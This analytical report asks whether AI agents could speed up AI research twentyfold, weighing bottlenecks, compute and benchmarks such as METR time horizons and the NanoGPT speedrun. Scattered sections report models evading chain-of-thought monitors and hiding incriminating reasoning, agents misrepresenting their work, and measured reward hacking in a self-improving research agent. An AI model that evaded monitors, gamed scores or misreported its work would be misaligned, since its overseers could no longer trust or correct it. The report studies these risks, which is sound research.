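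Pachocki responded to reports about Astra by saying its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This matters, according to Astral Codex Ten, because a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times takes eight layers' worth of steps. It can therefore think as far between tokens as an ordinary eight-layer model, and companies have been adding layers for years without objection. Astra still has to write down any longer line of thought. It is therefore much closer to an ordinary reasoning model than to AI 2027's neuralese, and its results in mathematics remain good evidence of what written reasoning can do.

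### Can people still read reasoning at this speed?

Readable reasoning lets developers look for bad intentions before a model acts on them. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues on a model that sometimes cheated at coding tasks. Checking only the code caught about 60% of its most common tricks, and checking the chain of thought as well caught 95%. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety but warns that it may be fragile.

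A chain of thought can become hard to read even without latent reasoning, because training rewards correct answers whether or not a person can follow the working. OpenAI's o3 began to use phrases such as "disclaim disclaim" in its reasoning. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* notes that the reasoning of later models, up to GPT-5.2, became more readable, probably because OpenAI corrected the problem.

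According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited to bad behaviour that needs little thought. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitoring in some tests. It is also the first released model to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to thezvi.

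Looping is probably not the main cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. The forum user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence of a strong link between prediction and unwritten reasoning. Ordinary progress will therefore lead models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, even if nobody adopts neuralese. It also helps explain why Astra needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy, because a better model makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing.

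The quantity of text is a separate problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 200,000 model copies, each writing 400 tokens per second, would produce 80 million tokens every second. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads between five and six tokens a second, so keeping up would require about 14 million people reading without a break. People could check samples and investigate alarms, but other AI systems would have to do almost all the reading. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such monitors are fallible.

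### Does a twentyfold speedup need latent reasoning?

Agents that reason in written text seem to be fast enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman AI researcher works 30 times as fast as a person, which takes about 250 tokens per second if human thought runs at 8 tokens per second. The agents in their workforce write faster than that.

The answer is less comfortable if research takes five times as much text. At 400 tokens per second, the agents would then work only ten times as fast as people. At the 40% effectiveness that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for a tenth of the compute, the speed factor in their calculation would fall from 7 to 4:

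4 (speed) × 3 (numbers) × 2.5 (quality) × 0.5 (lack of variety) = 15

Latent reasoning that doubled the agents' speed would make up most of this loss. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling serial labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.5, which would raise the speedup from 15 to about 22 times. Faster chips or more concise writing could do the same. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, which had a 90% range of 8 to 139. The result depends more on whether agents can match the best researchers' judgement than on whether they think in words.

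A twentyfold speedup could begin while agents still reason in text that people can read. That might change, because agents that do AI research could also work on making latent reasoning efficient to train. A company that adopted latent reasoning might not keep all of the extra speed. If it could no longer read its agents' reasoning, it would need other ways to check their work before relying on the results. Pachocki expects developers' confidence in their monitoring to limit AI progress more and more.

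## Which bottlenecks could keep the speedup below twenty?

Checking what agents have done takes time, and so do other parts of AI research that faster thinking does not shorten. How much these steps hold back the whole depends on their share of the total. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about programs split among several processors, and his rule, now called Amdahl's law, applies to any job whose steps wait for one another:

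speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated steps, and s is how many times faster those steps have become. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and agents now do 90 days' worth of it 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other ten stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times as fast as before.

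A twentyfold speedup means finishing 100 days of work in five. Even if agents did their part instantly, they would have to accelerate at least 95% of the work, because the rest could take no more than five days. If they are 100 times as fast as humans, they need to accelerate about 96%, because their own part takes almost a day. At the 30 times human speed that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, they need to accelerate just over 98%.

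Agents that accelerate 90% of the work can speed up research at most tenfold, and halving the remaining 10% would raise that limit to twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of tasks that only people can do as shrinking by μ% with each 1% improvement in AI technology. If μ is 1, the share halves whenever the technology level doubles. A company could therefore see modest speedups for a long time and then a large one fairly suddenly.

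Companies still seem far from handing 95% of the work to agents. In August 2026, agents handled 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only broad direction. If they had done that share instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the work would have gone 1.35 times as fast. The real gain is larger because staff also use AI for the other 74%.

### Training runs, review and data

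At twenty times the old pace, a year's worth of progress has to fit into 18 days. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. If every year's worth of progress required one such run, and all other work waited for it, the speedup could not exceed four.

While one model trains, agents can still test ideas for the next, so a long run delays the arrival of better agents more than it delays research by the existing ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest improving the same model repeatedly through post-training. More efficient training would help too, since a method that needs a fifth of the compute could cut a 90-day run to 18 days. The researchers are unsure how far either approach can go.

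Human review is harder to assess, because there seem to be no published measurements of how much research time it takes. Under Amdahl's law, the speedup cannot exceed ten if people spend one hour checking for every ten hours the work used to take. Waiting for decisions also slows research. If work stops for two days while managers approve a large experiment, a company working at twenty times the old pace loses as much progress as it used to make in 40 days.

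A company could let AI systems do most of the checking, but Chan, Winter and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Less human review would save time only if undetected mistakes didn't waste more time later.

Data may hold back some abilities much more than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers, but a robot's attempts have to be tested in the real world. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, features the same five researchers whose survey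 answers Kokotajlo and Lifland used. One of them argued that in fields like robotics, the best use of abundant AI labour might be to build laboratories that return physical results faster. AI could therefore improve very quickly at programming while its progress in robotics stayed close to the old pace.

### Can labour replace experiments?

Amdahl's law takes the list of steps as given. A company with far more research labour could change the list, for example by thinking longer about each experiment and running fewer of them. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

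Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labour and E is experimental compute, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α measures how much labour matters today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how high the pace can go. If σ is 1 or more, extra labour can keep raising the pace, though perhaps only in very large amounts.

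Give both inputs equal weight (α = 0.5) and hold compute fixed at 1. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5)

This is Amdahl's law with half of the work accelerated, so Y can never exceed 2, however large L becomes. For any negative ρ, the labour term approaches zero as L grows, leaving a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ), which reaches 20 when σ is about 0.81. With σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = L^0.5 × E^0.5, which has no ceiling, but a twentyfold speedup requires 20², or 400, times the labour.

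The table also shows what the formula gives for the 900-fold increase in labour that Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine.

| σ | ρ | Highest possible speedup | Speedup from 900 times the labour | Labour needed for a twentyfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 | Impossible |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 4.8 | Impossible |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 10 | About 108,000 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 | About 1,500 times |
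| 1 | 0 | None | 30 | 400 times |

A ceiling above 20 does not guarantee a twentyfold speedup. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling is 32, but a company would need more than 100,000 times today's labour to reach 20.

Redwood Research's formula has σ = 1, with slightly more weight on labour. With it, a twentyfold speedup would require about 230 times as much labour, which is well outside the range for which Redwood Research offers the formula.

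### Two answers from the same 27 observations

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from how much labour and compute AI companies bought. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, salaries, the rental price of chips and the compute used. If a company can easily replace people with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when salaries rise relative to the price of compute. The size of that response gives σ. For example, if a 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of compute goes with 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

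Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was therefore high, at 2.58. At that value and with equal weights, a twentyfold speedup would take only about 54 times the labour.

They then allowed for the possibility that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if researchers could not do without large experiments. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

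So the same data support both an easy twentyfold speedup and no speedup at all, depending on which kind of compute matters. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant fraction would give the same σ, because the method uses only how the quantities change together, but both estimates could be wrong if the fraction changed over time. The second estimate is more sensitive to such changes, because assuming a constant fraction amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

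In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) take σ = 1 as a baseline rather than estimating it, and ask how much weight compute should have. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises compute's share to about 75%. If a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of spending should match its exponent in the formula, so Ho and Whitfill give compute an exponent of two thirds and labour one third.

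With that weight, a twentyfold speedup would take 20³, or 8,000, times the labour, and 900 times the labour would give a speedup of just under ten. The weight also lowers the ceiling on the speedup when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.83, the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6, and a ceiling of 20 would require a σ of about 0.88.

The survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland used offers another rough check. They took its average answer to mean a tenfold speedup of algorithmic progress, the same as the CES formula gives with equal weights at σ = 0.83. On that reading, copies of today's staff would get a company halfway to a twentyfold speedup. No plausible number of extra copies would be enough to reach twenty, so the rest would have to come from better researchers or better use of the chips.

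Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on σ inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute teams get, then compare the results. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

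### Why the ceiling may be higher than in a factory

Without good measurements of σ in AI research, some sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which would limit the speedup to between five and six times. Tom Davidson argues against this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more hardware.

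Davidson points out that the ratio of labour to capital usually varies only about twofold in the industrial studies, whereas automated AI research would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a σ closer to 1. Davidson borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that when one input becomes plentiful, firms eventually invent ways of working that make better use of it. Factories may need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

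He also argues that compute matters because it allows experiments, and that companies can run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This raises E in the CES formula, and the ceiling rises in proportion. At σ = 0.71, for example, the ceiling is 5.7 with today's experiments, but it would be 20 if each chip could support 3.5 times as many equally useful experiments.

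The five interviewees described several ways to achieve this, but disagreed about how much they would help. Small experiments looked the most promising, because the main bottleneck is often the time it takes to write the code. Abundant labour could also prevent subtle errors, including experiments that run perfectly but test the wrong thing. One researcher thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might pick more of those. Another thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Agents would need good research taste to choose experiments better than people do.

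The gains from more efficient code have a clearer limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that a routine already using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. One interviewee said that large experiments already use their chips very efficiently. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements to algorithms cut a language model's training time by 1%. A company would need many gains of that size, or a few much larger ones, to run 3.5 times as many experiments.

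Some research needs few chips. The interviewees mentioned better scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose). One thought that a shortage of talent limited fine-tuning more than a shortage of compute did. Davidson stresses that only one such route has to work, since a company can move its effort to whichever research makes the best use of cheap labour.

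He concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. His main reason is that the industrial estimates imply ceilings he finds hard to believe, since he considers a limit below ten implausible and doubts one below 30. This comes close to assuming the answer, because the dispute is about how fast research could go with unlimited AI labour. Even if his range for ρ is right, the CES formula with equal weights gives a speedup of between 10 and 30 for 900 times the labour, so a twentyfold speedup remains uncertain.

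### Where the chips go now

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. The other 90% went to experiments, broadly defined to include test runs at different scales, basic research and generating synthetic training data. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each final run and compared the total with reports of OpenAI's spending.

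The 90% figure is evidence both for and against a large speedup. If agents chose or designed experiments better, the improvement would apply to most of the compute budget. But the figure also suggests that OpenAI found testing ideas worth nine times as much compute as training the finished models. It would hardly have used so much on experiments if its researchers could have worked out the answers by thinking alone, although in 2024 those researchers were all human.

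Running the agents now uses some of this compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this growth as a sign of how valuable the models had become. The interviewees left the agents' compute use out of their estimates because they were told to imagine the company had enough extra compute to run all the AI copies.

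Buying more chips would help only slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. At a multiplier of 20, a year's worth of progress would take about 18 days. If OpenAI's stock of chips tripled every year, it would grow by only about 6% in that time.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

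Most ways to save compute rely on smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's second model shows why these may not be enough. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, it improves a company's largest model as well as its test models, so a test that uses a hundredth of the compute is still a hundredth of full size. The company gains only if it learns to draw reliable conclusions from tests that are smaller relative to its largest model. Researchers who can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of full size can do 1,000 experiments with the compute of one full-size run. To raise the ceiling on the speedup, agents would have to become better at this than people are now.

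Davidson replies that large experiments cannot be essential, because algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade even though the number of such experiments that the world's compute could support fell. That number fell because the biggest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that algorithmic progress may have seemed steady because growing compute made the same few ideas more valuable. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations from that period on small models, changing one component at a time. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor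 of ten.

Researchers found much of the missing gain when they compared designs at several sizes. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, with up to about 29 million adjustable connection strengths. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest score at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better score. If this trend continued up to the size of a leading training run in 2023, an early version of the transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

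A better balance between model size and the amount of training text added another factor of 3.7 at that size. In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, and these two changes made up 88% of it, measured in doublings. With about a millionth of the compute, the total gain might have been only 20-fold. These figures rest on a long extrapolation from small models and leave out reasoning training and other advances since 2023.

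If future advances follow the same pattern, agents that can run only small experiments could overlook them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm might even make a small model worse and a large one better. Similarly, one of Forethought's interviewees said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. A University of Chicago team reached the same general conclusion from a review of past research and some small tests. One of its members reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

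Small experiments can mislead researchers. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used relatively small training runs to work out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger model and more text, and they recommended spending too much of it on the larger model. Researchers at DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, and later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original runs.

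Yet Gundlach and colleagues' experiment is evidence that small tests can work. They detected the transformer's growing advantage with models thousands of times smaller than the leading ones of 2023. A researcher who tested only one small size would see a modest gain, and would have to compare several sizes to see it increasing. However, Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had won. Agents would have to find the right trend among very many new ideas, some of which would look promising only by chance.

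Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, agents would have more reason to look for methods that work well with the chips they had, so past progress would be a poor guide to what they could find.

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test directly how well methods from small runs carry over to large ones, and to randomly assign researchers compute budgets to see how much each can discover. But a full-size test needs as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run it.

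## How well do agents do research engineering with a clear score?

In much of research engineering, a program can measure success, for example by timing the code or checking how well a trained model predicts text. Agents should do best on this kind of work, and researchers have also compared them most closely with people on it.

### How long a task can agents complete?

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it gets the number. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. In simplified form,

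probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is how long a task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. If b is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't succeed half the time on every task near its horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2.3 hours, but the model always solved about a third of the tasks of similar length and always failed another third.

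METR (2026) published revised time horizon estimates in January, using a task set with more long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra of METR, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out soon after the revision.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
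| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the newest models solve nearly everything in the set. The long tasks are also the least well measured, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts at roughly 16 hours. METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable.

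In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and thought 40 hours would be surprisingly high.

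The horizon doubled every 196 days on average from 2019, but METR's revised figures give 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their compute for reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards successful attempts. The November figure shows no clear slowdown yet.

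These rates depend on the choice of tasks. The January revision raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, although the model had not changed, and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Both changes made progress look faster.

### What the horizon leaves out

The people METR timed had never seen the tasks before, so a 12-hour task is one that would take a new employee 12 hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work. By METR's own account, a program scores every task, nobody has to coordinate with anyone else, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin quotes this list in *Against the METR graph* and argues that these differences make the graph nearly useless for predicting automation.

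Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because going from tasks that take minutes to tasks of the same kind that take days is a real gain in ability. But the task lengths agents can handle on one kind of work don't carry over to other kinds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of the company's actual research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

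The horizon also does not account for how much an agent spends on tokens and experiments, both of which matter to a company that is short of chips.

### RE-Bench: ahead at two hours, behind at 32

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, compared agents with human experts given the same amount of time on seven machine learning problems. Each problem has a continuous score, and one example is making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its output. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

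An agent that beats a person over two hours may not beat the person over 32 hours, even if it is run 16 times. METR explains this with a comparison to apple picking. Agents pick the low apples faster than people do but cannot reach the high ones. A second agent sent to the same tree finds no low apples left, while a person with a ladder can keep picking.

RE-Bench's problems later became part of the time-horizon tasks, which are now nearly too easy to measure the newest models. The problems also started with plenty of easy improvements available, because METR had written the starting code for the test. Many experts have already worked on a leading company's training code. To learn whether agents can improve code like that, researchers have used a public race.

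### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model is the size of the smallest GPT-2 and has to reach a fixed score for predicting text. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, but contestants may change almost anything else. Each record starts from the code of the last one, so the improvements accumulate.

The speedrun is a small-scale version of the research that goes into a company's main training runs, and developers have used some of its results elsewhere. The third record came from Muon, a method for adjusting a model's connection strengths during training. Developers later used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2.

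Agents did poorly at research engineering with a clear score in 2025. In the *Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), agents received the code for one speedrun record and had to match the next. Some also received hints, ranging from pseudocode to a short paper describing the improvement. Agents struggled to reproduce the known improvements even with detailed hints.

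By early 2026, agents had helped to set real records. In April, METR analysed the 77 records from the speedrun's first two years, which had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. With help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it sorted them by where the idea came from:

6.7 (imported) × 3.0 (adapted) × 1.6 (invented) ≈ 32

Contestants took the imported ideas straight from a paper or software library, changed the adapted ones substantially, and came up with the invented ones themselves. Imported and adapted ideas together made training about 20 times as fast, mainly by catching up with research done elsewhere. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. An agent that could only apply other people's ideas would probably help less at a company that is already ahead of everybody else, because such a company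 has much less to import.

Four of the 77 records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. METR warns against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because the four records look much like a random sample of recent human ones. Nobody has published how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

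### At what budget do people become better value?

In July 2026, METR ran its own agents on the speedrun and counted what they spent. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person would start to achieve more improvement than an agent given the same money.

The calculation needs a price for human progress. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, worth a 9.8% improvement in total, had taken about 142 hours, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion. Its estimates were lower than the contestants' own, and after correcting for this, METR arrived at 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

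Most of those hours go into ideas that fail. One contestant spent three days of a Christmas holiday trying about 30 ideas, and one worked. Yet the effort needed for a 1% gain stayed roughly constant as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR is surprised by this and doubts it would hold over a wider range.

METR then started six models from record 78 and gave each up to five days and about $10,000. Earlier trials from an older record had gone wrong because the models recalled the records that followed it. Claude Opus 4.7 had said it would apply known speedrun improvements. None of the models showed knowledge of the records after 78.

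The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the runs. Training times vary a little by chance, and the two models had kept results that were fast by luck. Both had expenditure horizons of zero, while the other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training 1.5% faster. At the human rate, spending $10,000 would have made it about 4% faster.

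The 1.5% is equivalent to about 24 hours of human effort, or three working days. Opus 4.8 needed up to five days and 32 chips to achieve it. On this heavily optimised problem, the agent was slower than one experienced contestant working normal hours.

The dollar figure is fragile because the price of human progress is so uncertain. METR recalculated the horizons of the two best models at other prices:

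| Human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human labor were two and a half times cheaper than METR assumes, Opus 4.8's horizon would shrink by a factor of 27. The agents' improvement is small, and its size does not depend on this assumption.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' work and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He was impressed that GPT-5.5 had measured where each training step lost time and rewritten the data-loading code. But he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help less with other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, most of them new combinations of a few settings.

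Agents and people also spent their money differently. Experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records, often working on a single chip, and one said ideas had held him back more than compute. METR blames its own setup for some of the agents' waste, since it gave them constant access to the chips. It expects a better setup to lower the cost of the same improvements but not to make them much larger. If agents need many more experiments than people to find the same improvement, a shortage of experimental compute will hold them back more than it holds back people.

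These results are for agents working alone. METR wrote that testing people and agents together would be very informative, and in November it ran a pilot of such a test. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the speedup over working without AI, but it shows that a newer model can help a person substantially on a task with a clear score.

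### A research agent that rewrites itself

Agents could also keep finding improvements after the easy ones run out by getting better at research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a research agent could improve the code that controls how it works. The paper comes from Weco AI, a company that builds such agents.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives some code, a score and a fixed budget that covers its tokens and experiments. It edits the code repeatedly and hands in one solution, which the researchers grade on data the agent has not seen. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's own code and past grades, then proposes a rewrite of that code. If the rewritten agent earns a higher average grade across the tasks, it replaces the old one.

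Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two other complete runs kept two and four rewrites.

The grade alone could be misleading because the system had selected rewrites that raised it. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four other benchmarks, including one on improving a weather model's forecasts, which was unlike any of the original tasks. The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on all four.

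The original agent always worked on its best solution so far, while the rewritten agent switched between five strategies and, every five steps, tried a different strategy on the best solution. It also read a short summary of its earlier work instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

The agent started from a human design, the staff's agent drove the outer loop, and people had built the tasks that made improvement measurable. All the gains came from the scaffolding around the agents' language models, which never changed. Comparing eight days with two years therefore does not show that the agent did research about 90 times as fast as people.

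For the gains to compound, the improved agent would also have to be better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in what they call the ignition test. They put an agent from halfway through the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the staff's agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The new agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to show that it was really faster, and more runs would have cost too much.

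All these final grades are close to the original run's 0.778. Better scaffolding may already have produced nearly all the improvement it could with those models and tasks, though three runs on each side are too few to be sure.

### Why do checkable tasks run ahead?

A program can often check an answer in mathematics or coding within seconds, so reinforcement learning can use huge numbers of attempts. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a promising research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and people may still disagree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes AI's uneven progress to this difference. In METR's November tests, AI models designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful.

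Quick checks also help while an agent is working, as in Karpathy's loop. A speedrun attempt takes about 85 seconds, so METR's 32 chips could run about 20,000 attempts in five days, ignoring startup time. By contrast, a three-month training run gives a company only one result. An agent that succeeds by trying many small changes loses most of its advantage there, unlike a researcher who can predict which change will work.

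A clear score can also reward the wrong thing. Some of the speedrun agents' gains came from tricks that worked only at the exact target score. Srikanth and colleagues measured this problem, known as reward hacking, on chip routines that agents had made faster in isolation. They put the routines into real training programs to see whether the gain survived. By this test, the original agent had cheated on 55% of the cases. After rewrites that also made it more capable, the final agent cheated on 32%. A company that accepted thousands of such improvements without checking them in real training runs would overestimate its progress.

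### From a score to a multiplier

A very high score on these tasks would be evidence that an agent is what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a superhuman coder, with a multiplier of 5. It might not be enough to establish this, since a company's engineers also work on code that has no single score. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent is what they call a superhuman AI researcher, with a multiplier of 25, because somebody has already chosen the problem and decided how to measure success.

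The speedrun gives a sense of how far agents working alone were from a twentyfold speedup in mid-2026. Between January 2025 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time by 57%. At that pace, a 1.5% cut takes about eight days, and Opus 4.8 achieved one in at most five. To go twenty times as fast as the contestants, an agent would have to make 100 days' worth of their progress in five days, cutting the training time by about 17%. It would then have to keep up that pace after the easiest improvements were gone.

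Even that would be an easier test than a company faces. The whole speedrun took about 1,650 hours of human work over two years, less than half of one full-time job, while a leading AI company has thousands of staff. But a company's code covers far more than one short training program and probably contains many inefficiencies that nobody has had time to fix. Agents could find more easy improvements there, and newer models than Opus 4.8 may find harder ones.

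## Can agents choose good experiments and carry out open-ended research?

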